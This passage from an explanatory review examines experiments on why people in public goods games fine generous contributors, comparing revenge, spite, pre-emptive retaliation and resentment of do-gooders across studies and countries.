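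If this interpretation is right, players could punish without resenting anyone. A calm player who only wanted money might pay $1 to make a rival look less generous. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competition over reputation increases antisocial punishment, but little evidence that the punishers felt ashamed, envious or judged.

The last round could help distinguish resentment from strategy. Once the observer has made a final choice, a player gains nothing by pushing a rival to give less in the future. A strategic player should then stop fining cooperators, while a resentful player might continue. Spiteful players might continue too, so the experimenter would also need to check whether the players who kept fining cooperators fined low contributors as much.

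It's also unclear why low contributors would benefit most from the strategy. If the observer always chooses the most generous player, fining A, the top contributor, helps B, the runner-up. D, the lowest contributor, won't be chosen unless A, B and C all cut their donations below D's, and D would have to pay for most of those fines. D would have more reason to fine A if observers sometimes choose someone else or if D mainly cares about not looking so much worse than everyone else. But among players who want to be chosen, the runner-up has the most reason to fine the top contributor. Data on whether the runner-up or the lowest contributor did most of the punishing would therefore help explain the result.

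Competition for a partner also resembles competition for money. Paál and Bereczkei's players won prizes for having the most points, and those who were behind punished more. Pleasant and Barclay's players could gain by being the most generous, and they punished generous people. In both games, players may just have punished whoever was competing with them for a reward. Experimenters could test whether generosity itself provokes people by having the observer choose partners for a morally neutral quality, such as skill at a puzzle, and seeing whether players punish the best puzzle-solvers just as much.

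Players in Muscat and Athens punished cooperators in the 16-city game, even though it had no observer and no later game for which anyone was choosing partners. They may have brought habits from ordinary life, where people who look ungenerous lose friends and partners, or they may have cared how they looked to three strangers who would never know their names. But competition for partners could then explain the punishment only indirectly, and Pleasant and Barclay found little antisocial punishment in their own groups without an observer, where nobody was choosing partners.

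### Would a bystander punish A?

If people punish cooperators for making them look bad, someone outside the group should have no reason to do it. Raihani and Power cite an experiment by Bone and colleagues in which third parties rarely punished very cooperative players. The third parties couldn't contribute to the project, so nobody could compare their generosity with the players'. Raihani and Power see this as evidence that comparison causes the hostility.

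Zhou, Jiao and Zhang (2016), in *Second-Party and Third-Party Punishment in a Public Goods Experiment*, also found less antisocial punishment by third parties, even though they punished more often and more severely overall. Unlike the third parties in Bone's experiment, they had already played a public goods game, so they could have compared A's contribution with their own earlier contributions. A person with a fragile self-image might have found this unpleasant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that third parties had stronger emotions towards free riders, which would explain their severity without reference to do-gooders.

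Third parties also differ from group members in ways unrelated to looking bad. A's group can't have fined them, so they have nothing to avenge, and they don't need to fear a fine from A. Revenge and pre-emptive retaliation therefore also predict that third parties will leave A alone. The result is stronger evidence against harm-seeking spite, because someone who enjoys other people's losses should enjoy them from outside the group too.

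Monin's experiments with refusers avoid some of this ambiguity, since nobody could fine anyone and uninvolved people still felt differently about the refusers than those who had complied. But the experiments measured liking, not punishment. A more useful experiment would let bystanders pay to punish after half of them had made a stingy choice in an unrelated task. If the stingy half punished A more, neither revenge nor fear could easily explain it.

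### Do the most generous people receive the most fines?

If resentment drives the punishment, D should punish A more than B, and B more than C, so the targeting slope should be positive among people who gave more than the punisher. The slope was negative in most of the 16 cities. Herrmann and colleagues still listed do-gooder derogation as a possible motive, but Cheung points out that a negative slope seems to conflict with it.

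Other experiments got different results. Cheung notes that Fehr and Gächter found a negative but statistically insignificant slope in 2000, while Umut Ones and Louis Putterman found a clearly positive one in two of their three treatments in 2007. The next table adds Cheung's own result and those from Haifa. It gives only the direction of each result because the studies don't all measure generosity against the same benchmark.

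| Experiment | Punishment as the target's contribution rises |
|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues, most cities | falls |
| Fehr and Gächter (2000) | falls, but not clearly |
| Ones and Putterman | rises in two of three treatments |
| Cheung, students who gave nothing | falls slightly |
| Suleiman and Samid, fixed groups | rises |
| Suleiman and Samid, changing groups | no clear rise |

A single slope relating punishment to contributions can also hide how often the most generous people are punished. In Andrews's estimates for the 16 cities, free riders were most likely to punish others who gave nothing, but they were also more than four times as likely to punish a full contributor as someone who gave half. A straight line through these estimates would slope down and miss the increase in punishment for full contributors. Free riders could therefore resent full contributors and still produce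 a negative slope by punishing other free riders even more.

Pooling hostile and friendly groups can create a false sign of revenge, and it could also hide resentment. If members of hostile groups contribute less, people who contribute more will receive fewer fines on average across the pooled groups, even if every group fines its own top contributor most. Herrmann and colleagues controlled for what the punisher, the target and the rest of the group contributed, which should remove some of this problem but probably not all.

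Cheung's experiment doesn't have this problem, because every student planned fines for the same ten combinations of contributions. Students punished somebody in 375 cases. They punished the higher contributor of the other two players more heavily in only seven of these, all from three students. In five cases, from two students, the highest contributor was the only person punished. This is the strongest evidence against resentment as a common motive for antisocial punishment.

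But the design gave resentment little chance to develop. Students played the game once, and nobody chose partners. They responded to contributions that the others might have made, and it may be hard to feel shown up by a hypothetical contribution. The rise in Haifa's fixed groups may mean that resentment takes time to build, although guesses about who had imposed earlier fines could also explain it.

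### The fate of the best contributor

In small groups, it is hard to tell whether punishers object to generosity in general or to the one person who gives most, so Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) used groups of twelve in *Justine Effect*. They named the effect after the Marquis de Sade's heroine Justine, whose goodness brings her nothing but misfortune.

The players were 118 people in Prague, mostly science students. They played six rounds with punishment and six without, and the experimenters rematched them after every round. Each player had 20 Czech crowns per round. The experimenters doubled the contributions to the project and divided the total equally. Players saw what the others had given but couldn't tell who had given it or track anyone between rounds.

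Overall, people who gave more received much less punishment (a rank correlation of −0.67). But among contributions in the top quarter of a group, those who gave more received more punishment (a correlation of +0.25). Punishment was lowest for people ranked around ninth or tenth out of twelve, counting up from the lowest contributor. Kuběna and colleagues found that a U-shaped curve fitted significantly better than one that falls and then stays flat. The upturn appeared in eight of the ten groups.

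| Contributors in a round | Average penalty marks received |
|---|---|
| All players | about 1.6 |
| Above the median, but not the highest | 0.16 |
| Highest | 0.31 |
| Highest by a wide margin | 0.47 |

The most generous players thus received about twice as many marks as other generous players, or more if they gave far more than everyone else, but still far fewer than the average player. A player who wanted to avoid punishment would do best to give a little less than the most generous players, but giving the most would be much safer than giving the least.

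The upturn is probably less certain than the statistics suggest. The top-quarter correlation uses 206 contributions, but they aren't independent, because the same players appear in several rounds. A few determined punishers could also have produced much of the pattern. Kuběna and colleagues identified 25 "malicious" players, of whom 15 punished the highest contributor at least once.

They counted players as malicious if they punished higher contributors more heavily than lower ones in the same round and punished someone who gave more than the median. Herrmann and colleagues had instead compared the target's contribution with the punisher's. Under the new definition, free riders could punish other free riders without counting as malicious. The malicious players were still low contributors, both with and without punishment in the game.

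Spite is an unlikely explanation for the upturn because the most generous players were the most expensive to harm. A penalty mark cost the punisher the same whoever received it, but it took 10% of the target's earnings, and the most generous players had earned the least. If the group gave an average of 12 crowns, a player who gave nothing would earn 44 and a player who gave 20 would earn 24. One mark would take 4.4 crowns from the first player but only 2.4 from the second. According to Kuběna and colleagues, harming the highest contributor cost about one and a half times as much, on average, as doing the same damage to the cheapest target. People who just wanted others to lose money, or wanted to get ahead of them, should have punished free riders.

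Resentment would explain why some players paid extra to hurt the most generous person, but Kuběna and colleagues prefer to explain it by envy, which they suggest is stronger toward people who seem unlike oneself. Players knew only each other's contributions, so the free rider would see the most generous player as the least similar. This explanation doesn't require the free rider to feel inferior or judged.

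Resentment doesn't easily explain the malicious players' other fines. These 25 people had 150 chances to punish, one per player per round. They punished nobody in 31 of these, only low contributors in 56, and both low and high contributors in 42, which leaves at most 21 in which they punished only high contributors. They often fined other free riders, the people most like them, and tended to spare those in the middle. Kuběna and colleagues admit that a dislike of dissimilar people doesn't predict this. A free rider who feels shown up by a high contributor also has no obvious reason to fine another free rider, so resentment can explain only some of what these players did.

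Revenge is also still a possible explanation. Kuběna and colleagues accept that punished free riders may have blamed the most generous players, assuming that people who give a lot also punish a lot. Rematching the players made it harder for free riders to find whoever had punished them, but they could still hold a grudge against generous people in general. The first round with punishment would be the best place to look for resentment, because nobody had been punished yet, so any extra punishment of the most generous players couldn't be revenge.

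## Which observations tell one motive from another?

Fines in the first round can't be revenge, but any of the other four motives could produce them. Experimenters can't identify a motive from a single observation, so they have to compare how a player behaves as the rules change. The table shows what a player with only one motive would do in a four-person game like the one played in the 16 cities, where everyone punishes at the same time and nobody learns who fined them.

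| Motive | Punishes in round one? | After receiving a fine | When expecting a fine | At a 1:1 fee-to-fine ratio | When someone will choose a partner | Preferred target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | no | more | no change | continues, perhaps less | no change | whoever the player blames for the earlier fine |
| Pre-emptive retaliation | yes | more, if another fine seems likelier | more | stops if the aim is to keep a lead | more, if fines seem likelier | whoever the player expects a fine from |
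| Relative-payoff spite | yes | no change | no change | stops | more, if winning a partner pays | a rival, whatever the rival gave |
| Harm-seeking spite | yes | no change | no change | stops, unless the taste for harm is very strong | no change | whoever is cheapest to harm |
| Do-gooder derogation | yes | no change | no change | continues, perhaps less | more | the highest contributor |

Pre-emptive retaliation can occur in round one, because a low contributor can already expect a fine. Both kinds of spite can too, because neither needs a provocation. Do-gooder derogation can also start then, because players see one another's contributions before they punish. But resentment may take several rounds to build, so a first round in which no one punishes cooperators is weaker evidence against do-gooder derogation than against spite.

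Being fined gives a vengeful player a new reason to punish. It affects a pre-emptive retaliator only by making another fine seem more likely. Under the simple formulas for spite given earlier, a fine doesn't change how much a spiteful player values a bigger lead or the target's loss. It also doesn't make a high contributor look more generous, so it shouldn't affect do-gooder derogation.

Expecting a fine should affect only players who retaliate pre-emptively. A vengeful player responds to fines already received, and a spiteful player gets the same satisfaction from punishing whether or not a fine is coming. A resentful player would still resent the high contributor if there were no risk of being fined.

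Both kinds of spite should stop at 1:1 for the reasons given earlier, except in a harm-seeker with an unusually strong taste for harm. Pre-emptive retaliation also stops if the player only wants to keep a lead, but a player who wants to repay an expected fine might still pay. Someone who wants revenge or resents the target might also pay, though probably less often than when harm costs less.

Do-gooder derogation should increase when an observer will choose one of the players as a partner, because a generous player makes the others less likely to be chosen. The observer gives a vengeful player nothing new to avenge and doesn't make other players' losses more enjoyable to someone who likes causing harm. Pre-emptive retaliation may increase if competition to be chosen makes players think they are more likely to be fined. Relative-payoff spite may also increase if the chosen player earns extra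 money, because a rival could then get further ahead.

People who punish out of revenge or pre-emptive retaliation target suspected punishers, who are often high contributors. Someone motivated by relative-payoff spite punishes whichever rival they have in mind. A harm-seeker punishes whoever is cheapest to fine, which could be anyone if all fines cost the same. Only do-gooder derogation requires the punisher to single people out for giving more.

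Another test is whether players will pay to find out who gave what. A player who resents what others gave needs this information, but one who only wants to do harm does not. *Homo homini lupus* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) cites an experiment by Page, Putterman and Garcia in which free riders were less willing than cooperators to buy this information. The paper suggests that some antisocial fines are simply aggression and have little to do with what the target gave. But free riders may have been less willing to buy it just because they prefer to keep their money.

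### How reliable is the price test?

In the Zurich experiment described earlier, no defector fined a cooperator when the fine cost the punisher as much as it took from the target. But Sylwester and colleagues report that in Carpenter's 2007 study of Americans, the price of punishing didn't affect whether free riders punished cooperators.

In a 2008 experiment, Egas and Riedl varied both what a fine cost the punisher and how much it took from the target. Antisocial fines made up 28% of all fines when a fine cost the punisher less than it took from the target. In the two conditions where both lost the same amount, they made up 22.3% and 18.5%. They still made up 13% when the punisher lost three times as much as the target. Relative-payoff spite can't explain these last fines, because they left the punisher worse off relative to the target.

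Raihani and Bshary cite the same experiment as evidence that antisocial punishment is extremely rare at equal cost. Both descriptions could be right, because people punish less overall when punishing costs more, so a fifth of the fines can be very few. A drop in antisocial punishment at 1:1 is therefore some evidence of spite, but experimenters should report the number of fines as well as the antisocial share.

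### Explanations that need none of these motives

Players who misunderstand the rules or click the wrong button should fine others regardless of how much those others gave, what the fine costs or whether anyone will choose a partner. Their fines should also become rarer as they learn the game. Even a low error rate can make many people look antisocial. If someone who never wants to punish fines by mistake in 5% of decisions, the chance that they fine at least one cooperator in six opportunities is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%.

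Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, argue that random errors were rare in the 16 cities. They compared each target's contribution with the group's median that round. Players punished at 46% of opportunities when the target was below the median, 18% when the target was above it, and only 8% when the target was exactly at it. Random fines would have hit all three kinds of target at the same rate.

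A weakness of this argument is that the 8% figure may partly reflect peaceful groups rather than careful punishers. When everyone in a group gives the same amount, they are all at the median, and such groups probably have less to quarrel about.

Some players may also punish because the game gives them nothing else to do. Sylwester and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a 2009 experiment by Rand and others in which players could pay to reward people as well as to punish them, and punishment almost disappeared. But those players weren't anonymous, so they may have avoided punishing for fear of retaliation.

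Another explanation is that people punish any departure from the group's usual behaviour. A player who enforces such a norm should fine people who contribute more or less than usual and leave those in the middle alone. Eriksson and colleagues interpret the low figure at the median this way, and suggest that low contributions cause more offence than high ones.

Experimenters could separate norm enforcement from resentment by changing what the group usually gives. Suppose a player who gave 4 tokens can punish someone who gave 16. If the player resents anyone who gives more, it shouldn't matter much whether the rest of the group gave 8 or 16. If the player is enforcing a norm, they should accept a contribution of 16 when most of the group gives 16.

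Eriksson and colleagues also found that people who punished low contributors more often tended to punish high contributors more often too (the correlation within groups averaged 0.29). Enforcing a norm would produce this pattern, but so would being quick to punish in general.

Their own experiment, with 160 people in Sweden, makes the norm explanation less convincing. In some rounds, players decided how many of another member's 20 tokens to put in the shared project. Each token returned half a token to every member, so its owner lost half a token. Players gave away many of each other's tokens from the beginning, which made high contributions normal. Yet they were much more likely to fine someone for giving away many of their tokens than for giving away a few.

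The change was clear even among people who had punished low contributors in ordinary rounds but never high ones. When someone else was giving away their tokens, 60% of them punished a high contribution at least once, and 37% punished a low one. They seem to have been reacting to their own losses rather than to a departure from the norm. Confused players probably wouldn't have changed their targets to suit the new rules, so the change is also better evidence against error than the low figure at the median.

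Finally, some punishers may want to push above-average contributors to give even more, as Herrmann and colleagues suggested. They should leave alone full contributors, who can't give more. They should also stop punishing in the last round and whenever the target won't find out about the fine. Their targeting slope should be negative, as it was in most of the 16 cities.

According to Sylwester and colleagues, antisocial fines were followed by clearly lower contributions in only four of the cities: Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul. They suggest that people who don't know who fined them may assume they deserved it. But the lack of a clear drop in the other cities doesn't show that people there gave more after being fined, or that the punishers meant to encourage them.

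A 2003 experiment by Masclet and others offers a better test, because some players could express disapproval without costing anyone money. They reprimanded people who gave less than they did, but not people who gave more. Players who could impose fines punished both. Someone who wanted to encourage a good contributor, enforce a norm or just express resentment could have done so for free, so the result suggests that many people who punish high contributors want them to lose money.

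### Four invented punishers

The four players in the next table are invented. Each plays many rounds in groups of four. The experimenters sometimes change the price of a fine, sometimes bring in an observer who will choose a partner, and sometimes let only one randomly selected player punish. They keep that player's identity secret from the others so that the target can't work out who imposed the fine.

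| Player | Behaviour | Motives that survive | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | fines the top contributor, but only after receiving a fine | revenge, pre-emptive retaliation | let only W punish after W has received a fine |
| X | fines others in round one, but only when they can punish too | pre-emptive retaliation, or spite held back by a reluctance to hurt the defenceless | show X how harshly or leniently earlier groups punished |
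| Y | fines everyone at 1:3, starting in round one, and nobody at 1:1 | both kinds of spite, pre-emptive retaliation | let only Y punish, then offer a fine that leaves every gap the same |
| Z | fines only the top contributor, and only when a partner will be chosen | do-gooder derogation, competition for the partner's money, pre-emptive retaliation | let only Z punish, then remove the money |

W punished nobody in round one, which rules out spite and makes resentment less likely. But the fine gave W something to avenge and a reason to expect another fine. Revenge is the better explanation if W still punishes when nobody else can, and pre-emptive retaliation is the better one if W stops. W may also have learned from the fine that people punish each other in this game. The experimenters could test this by letting W see somebody else receive a fine, again in a round when only W can punish. Someone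 copying the group might then start punishing, while someone who only wants revenge would have no reason to.

Suppose X punishes cooperators in round one when the other players can also punish, but not when they can't. This can't be revenge, because no one has punished X yet. Spite and resentment would give X just as much reason to punish in both cases. The pattern therefore points to pre-emptive retaliation, unless X is spiteful but feels bad about hurting people who can't respond. To separate these two explanations, experimenters could let everyone punish and show X a true record of either a harsh group or a lenient one. If X punishes out of fear, X should impose fewer fines after seeing the lenient record. If X is only reluctant to hurt defenceless people, the record should make no difference, because the others can punish in both cases.

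If Y fines others in round one, revenge can't be the only motive, because nobody has fined Y yet. Resentment of high contributors wouldn't lead Y to punish low contributors too. If Y stops fining at a ratio of 1:1, where a fine costs Y as much as it takes from the target, that is consistent with relative-payoff spite, a mild form of harm-seeking spite, or an attempt to protect a lead against expected fines. If Y still punishes at 1:3, where the target loses three times what Y pays, and nobody else can punish, Y isn't acting out of fear of a fine.

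To separate the two kinds of spite, the experimenters could then offer Y a single fine that costs Y three tokens and takes three from each of the other players. The fine would leave every gap in payoffs unchanged, so someone with relative-payoff spite wouldn't buy it, but a harm-seeker might.

Assigning one point to each player in the ordinary game has the same result, so Y already looks more like a harm-seeker. But Y may have mistakenly considered only one rival at a time. Showing Y everyone's final earnings before the decision would make that mistake less likely.

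Z's punishment of the top contributor fits do-gooder derogation, but Z may just want the money that comes with being chosen as a partner. If competition makes people more aggressive, Z might also fear that the top contributor will attack. The experimenters could remove that fear by letting only Z punish, and remove the financial motive by having the observer name the most generous player without giving anyone money. If Z still punishes the top contributor, Z probably cares about the comparison itself. If Z also keeps punishing after the observer's final choice, when it can no longer affect that choice, resentment is a more likely motive than strategy.

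### Sorting real players

In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each play six one-round games. In five of the games, a partner could steal 20 pence from the participant. In the other, the partner could steal from a third person.

In each of six games, participants could pay 10 pence to fine their partner. They decided in advance what to do if the partner stole and if the partner didn't, making twelve decisions per person. The fine was 30 pence in five games and 10 pence in the other. Starting amounts varied, so a successful thief could end up behind, level with or ahead of the victim. In one game, a computer decided whether the theft happened.

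Before running the study, Claessens and colleagues listed the decisions that each motive should produce. For example, someone who wanted to improve their relative position would fine thieves and innocent partners alike in every game except the one with a 1:1 ratio, much as Y does. Only four people followed this pattern exactly. Eleven matched the pattern for revenge, and 873 (43%) never punished. The study defines antisocial punishment as punishing all of the innocent partners and none of the thieves, and nobody did this. That definition is much narrower than the usual one, and many participants punished an innocent partner at some point.

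Requiring an exact match excludes many people who follow a rule but sometimes make mistakes. Someone with a 5% error rate would follow their rule in all twelve decisions only 54% of the time. Claessens and colleagues therefore also used a statistical model that allowed for errors and for people who chose at random. Never punishing was still the most common strategy, followed by using fines to make everyone's earnings more equal.

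However, the model could fit only the strategies on its list, which left out one common pattern, punishing only the partner who stole from a third person. When the researchers added this pattern, the estimate for equalising everyone's earnings fell, and the estimate for avoiding being worse off than the partner rose.

Participants punished innocent partners no less at 1:1, when they had to pay as much as the partner lost. Relative-payoff spite predicts less punishment at that ratio, so it can't explain all of these fines. Mistakes or random choices might account for some of them. People who said they wanted to punish those who had done no harm also tended to say they had made decisions at random (a correlation of 0.58).

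### From behaviour to motive

The label for a pattern can depend on the researcher's definition. In the six games, the patterns for revenge and for deterring a thief differ in only one of twelve decisions. Of the two, only the vengeful player is expected to fine the partner when the computer decided on the theft. But many people wouldn't call that revenge, since the partner had done nothing. Sylwester and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by de Quervain and others in which only three of 14 people punished a partner for an unfair outcome that was due to chance.

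Even a complete record of someone's decisions can establish only a rule for when they punish, not what they feel. W might be furious about the earlier fine, or might calmly believe that people should always answer a fine with another. W would behave the same way in either case when no one else can punish.

Researchers have also disagreed about what motivates punishment in one-round games. Many took it as evidence of a desire for retribution, because the punisher wouldn't meet the target again and had no future behaviour to influence. But someone could want to teach a stranger a lesson even if they gain nothing from it. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions the retribution explanation by testing whether people punish differently when they expect to learn how the punishment affected the target.

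Motives can also combine so that one of them is hidden. Suppose Z always values each token the top contributor loses at 0.2 tokens, out of spite, and resentment adds another 0.2 when an observer will choose a partner. A fine that costs Z one token and takes three from the top contributor is then worth 0.6 tokens to Z without an observer and 1.2 with one. Z therefore punishes only when there is an observer, which looks like pure resentment, even though Z wouldn't punish without the spite either. Because the fine depends on both motives, an experiment that removed only one would make that motive look responsible for the whole fine.

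Asking people why they punished sometimes helps to identify their motive. Claessens and colleagues had participants rate a list of possible reasons after the games. The ratings matched behaviour for several strategies, including enforcing a norm, making earnings equal and trying to get ahead, but did not clearly match it for revenge or deterrence.

The matches could mean that people know why they punish, but participants gave their reasons after making all twelve decisions, so they could have come up with reasons that fitted what they remembered doing. Experimenters could reduce this problem by asking for reasons after a few games and using the answers to predict what each participant does in a game they haven't seen.

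## How much does each motive explain, and why does the mix differ between societies?

Most of the experiments so far test whether a single motive can lead people to punish cooperators. To measure how much each motive contributes, researchers have to sort all the fines, or all the people who impose them, by motive. Belianin (2013) tried this in *Punishment Without Crime* with 320 students in Moscow, Perm and Tomsk.

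### Three Russian cities

In groups of four, the students played one round without punishment and one with it, so nobody had an earlier fine to avenge. Removing a token from another player cost 0.1 tokens in some sessions (a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:10) and 0.5 tokens in the others (1:2).

In the cheaper sessions, students learned about two more options after choosing their fines. They could first buy insurance against fines from each of the other members, either with new money or by giving up fines they had just chosen. They could then choose to have the money taken from a target destroyed or shared between the other two members. Belianin reasoned that someone who punished as a precaution would swap fines for insurance, and that someone who wanted to come out ahead would never give money to a rival.

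Belianin calls a fine "spiteful" if the target gave strictly more than the punisher. Of 278 fines, 78 were spiteful. In the cheaper sessions, 40 of the 46 spiteful fines came with insurance, compared with 68 of the 110 fines on lower contributors. Spiteful punishers also bought more insurance, and mostly paid for it by giving up fines.

Many people who fined cooperators therefore seem to have expected fines themselves, as in Cheung's experiment. But insurance makes sense for anyone who expects to lose money, whatever their reason for punishing, even if they only want to end up with more than others. Spending 0.1 tokens on a fine improves the punisher's position relative to the target by 0.9 tokens, and insurance against a fine that is sure to come gives the same improvement relative to everyone else in the group for the same price.

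Other clues suggest that competition was a motive. When asked for their reasons, 43% of spiteful punishers said they wanted to earn more than the people they fined, and only 9% mentioned fear of losing money to them. Belianin adds that in every session at least one student asked who had earned the most.

Spiteful fines were also larger when fining was cheaper, averaging 6.7 tokens at 1:10 and 3.2 at 1:2, while the size of fines on lower contributors hardly changed. By the formula given earlier for a punisher's total lead over the group, each token spent on fines adds seven tokens to that lead at 1:10 and subtracts one at 1:2. Relative-payoff spite therefore explains the large fines in the 1:10 sessions well, but it explains the 32 spiteful fines in the 1:2 sessions only if the punishers were comparing themselves with one rival at a time.

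Belianin then used a statistical model to divide the fines between motives.

| Target | Motive assigned by the model | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| Gave less than the punisher | anger at the contribution | 12% |
| Gave less than the punisher | precaution | 59% |
| Gave more than the punisher | wanting to get ahead | 11% |
| Gave more than the punisher | precaution | 18% |

On these figures, precaution accounts for about three fifths of spiteful fines and competition for the rest. But the paper is inconsistent about competition's share, which it puts at about a third in the introduction and 82% in the discussion of the model's estimates.

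The label "precaution" is also doubtful. The model has no measure of how much punishment each student expected. It assumes that players expect the same fines they impose, and it treats precaution as a constant that captures whatever the other variables don't explain. It mostly separated large fines from small ones. Every spiteful fine it assigned to competition was the maximum of ten tokens, while those it assigned to precaution averaged 2.6. A small fine could come from fear, mild spite or a mistake.

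The model had no category for resentment of generous people, so it couldn't detect it. Belianin checked one version of that motive separately. If people punished because they wanted to be the most generous, they should have planned to give more than the others, but this was true for only seven of the 78 spiteful fines. This counts against rivalry over generosity, but a player who gave little might still have felt judged.

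### Sorting people by whom they punish

Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, sorted the students in the 16-city study by whom they punished and left their motives open. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a few types of people and works out from the data what each type does and how common it is. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), a working paper with the same title, explains the method. Leaving out the controls, a player of type $k$ has an inclination to punish of

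$$p^*_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{1k}\,(g_j - g_i) + \beta_2 \min(g_j - g_i,\,0) + \dots$$

and spends that amount if it is above zero and nothing otherwise. Only $\beta_{1k}$ differs between types. It is the targeting slope for people who gave more than the punisher.

The computer then repeats a few steps:

1. It starts with a guess about each type's slope and its share of the population.
2. For each student, it calculates how likely that student's 30 punishment decisions would be under each type's equation.
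3. It combines these likelihoods with the shares to get the probability that the student belongs to each type.
4. It re-estimates the slopes and shares, giving each student weight in each type according to those probabilities, and goes back to step 2 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the first type makes up 35% of the population, and a student's decisions are four times as likely under that type as under the other. The probability that the student belongs to the first type is $0.35 \times 4 / (0.35 \times 4 + 0.65)$, or 68%. At the end, the method assigns each student to the more probable type.

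The 2019 version found that 35.3% of students punished both free riders and cooperators, and 64.7% punished only free riders. In the 2020 version, Bruhin and colleagues first set aside the students who never punished anyone.

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | no separate category | 17.7% |
| Punish free riders only | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Punish free riders and cooperators | 35.3% | 30.3% |

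The students and their decisions were the same, so the shares changed only because the categories did. Bruhin and colleagues also tried a model with three types in 2019, but it couldn't clearly assign many students to one type, so they kept two. That is a sensible way to choose a summary, but it doesn't show that only two kinds of punisher exist.

The types weren't very stable either. When the model classified students separately on the first and last five rounds, 76% stayed in the same type, which Bruhin and colleagues take as evidence of stability. But most of these students were in the larger type both times. Of the 314 who punished cooperators in the first half, only 153 (49%) were still in that type in the second. That is about twice the type's share of the whole population, so the type does capture something lasting.

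Several motives could put someone in the type that punishes cooperators. Its targeting slope is positive, which fits both do-gooder derogation and revenge against the people most likely to have punished. The larger type's slope is negative, which could explain why the overall slope was negative in most cities. But the model put students in the first type partly because they punished generous people more, so it probably overestimates that type's slope. The slope fell from 0.12 to 0.06 when Bruhin and colleagues estimated each type separately.

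Both types punished more after being fined, and the effect was larger in the type that punished cooperators (0.27 compared with 0.15). Revenge may therefore be stronger in that type, but it doesn't seem to distinguish the two types, because the other also reacts to fines, mainly by punishing free riders.

The types help explain the differences between cities. In the 2019 version, between 44% and 59% of students in the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist places punished cooperators, compared with 18–22% in the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian ones. Punishment of free riders varied so little because both types punish them. Groups in which every student punished cooperators earned 41% less than groups in which none did.

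Athens and Istanbul don't fit as well. Only 24% of students there belonged to the type that punished cooperators, although spending on antisocial punishment was among the highest. One possible reason is that many students in these cities gave little and fined others who had given the same amount. Those fines count as antisocial, but they don't help distinguish the types, because the term with $\beta_{1k}$ is zero when two players give the same amount.

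### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for features of countries that might predict how their students punished. They measured norms of civic cooperation with a survey that asked people how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or avoid paying fares. The countries scored between 6.91 and 9.79 out of 10, with higher scores for stricter attitudes. The second measure was an index of the rule of law, based partly on trust in the police and courts. Scores on this index ranged from −1.23 to 1.96.

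The table gives the regression coefficients after controls for contributions, the round and the students' backgrounds.

| | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Civic norms, without the rule of law | +0.410 | −1.093 |
| Rule of law, without civic norms | +0.164 (not significant) | −0.641 |
| Civic norms, with both included | +0.371 | −0.740 |
| Rule of law, with both included | +0.067 (not significant) | −0.618 |

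Students from countries with stricter civic norms punished free riders more and cooperators less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished cooperators less, but showed no clear difference in how much they punished free riders. The coefficients measure an inclination to punish rather than tokens spent, and can be compared by multiplying each by the range of country scores on its measure. With both measures included, moving from the lowest-scoring country to the highest is associated with a drop in the inclination to punish cooperators of about 2.1 for civic norms and 2.0 for the rule of law.

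The regression for antisocial punishment uses about 20,000 decisions, but the students came from only 15 countries. The margins of error allow for similarities between members of the same group but not between students from the same country, so they probably make the link with national institutions look more certain than it is. Countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer and differ in many other ways.

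If the rule of law explains why antisocial punishment varies between societies, revenge should be the motive that varies, because people who trust the courts have less need to retaliate themselves. The experiments give this only limited support. The clearest signs of revenge came mostly from cities with little antisocial punishment, such as Boston and Zurich. Rand and Nowak's analysis also suggests that some cities already differed in the first round, before anyone had a fine to avenge.

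Civic norms could restrain people from punishing cooperators, whatever their motive. Students in Boston may feel as much anger or spite as students in Muscat but think it is wrong to take money from someone who has helped the group. The difference between the cities would then come from their norms rather than from the strength of these motives.

### Strangers and rivals

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in collectivist societies, where people deal mostly with members of close-knit networks. People from these societies may have been more likely to see the strangers in their group as outsiders. If so, they may have taken more revenge because they resented being fined by outsiders, or retaliated pre-emptively more often because they expected outsiders to be hostile. But researchers usually class China as collectivist too, and there was little antisocial punishment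 in Chengdu.

In their 2013 review, Sylwester and colleagues attribute the variation between societies to competition for status. They argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression, and that it can benefit the punisher where people's welfare depends on their position within their own group. On this account, relative-payoff spite is the motive that varies.

Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the review, developed the argument with Mitchell and Powers in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*. In their analogy, if a family has only one pie, each member can get more only by taking it from the others. If the family can bake more pies together and compete with other families, its members may get more by cooperating.

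They tested this idea with simulations in which strategies that earned more left more offspring. Antisocial punishment never did better than the other strategies as long as punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff. When they assumed that punishing brought a small direct benefit, such as status, it spread if groups broke up every generation, but not if groups stayed together for 30 generations. The simulations show how local competition could favour antisocial punishment, but only by assuming this benefit. Fines in the 16 cities were anonymous and couldn't earn anyone status, so this explanation, like Rand and Nowak's, works only if players brought the habit from outside the experiment.

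Bryson and colleagues also object to reading the national correlations as causal. Antisocial punishment is more common in countries with lower incomes and a weaker rule of law, but punishing cooperators might hold back institutions and growth. Wealth may also let people risk trusting strangers. Bryson and colleagues think the influence probably runs in both directions.

Bryson and colleagues' analysis of the 16 cities also provides some evidence against do-gooder derogation. They counted how many students gave all 20 tokens in the first round of their first game without punishment. Cities with more of these full contributors had less antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.62), while the share who gave nothing made no clear difference. Groups that included a full contributor also had less antisocial punishment. If resentment of generous people were the main motive, we would expect the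 opposite. They suggest that a very generous player signals that the others belong to a trusted group. But people who live among antisocial punishers may also have learned to avoid standing out.

### India and the limits of student samples

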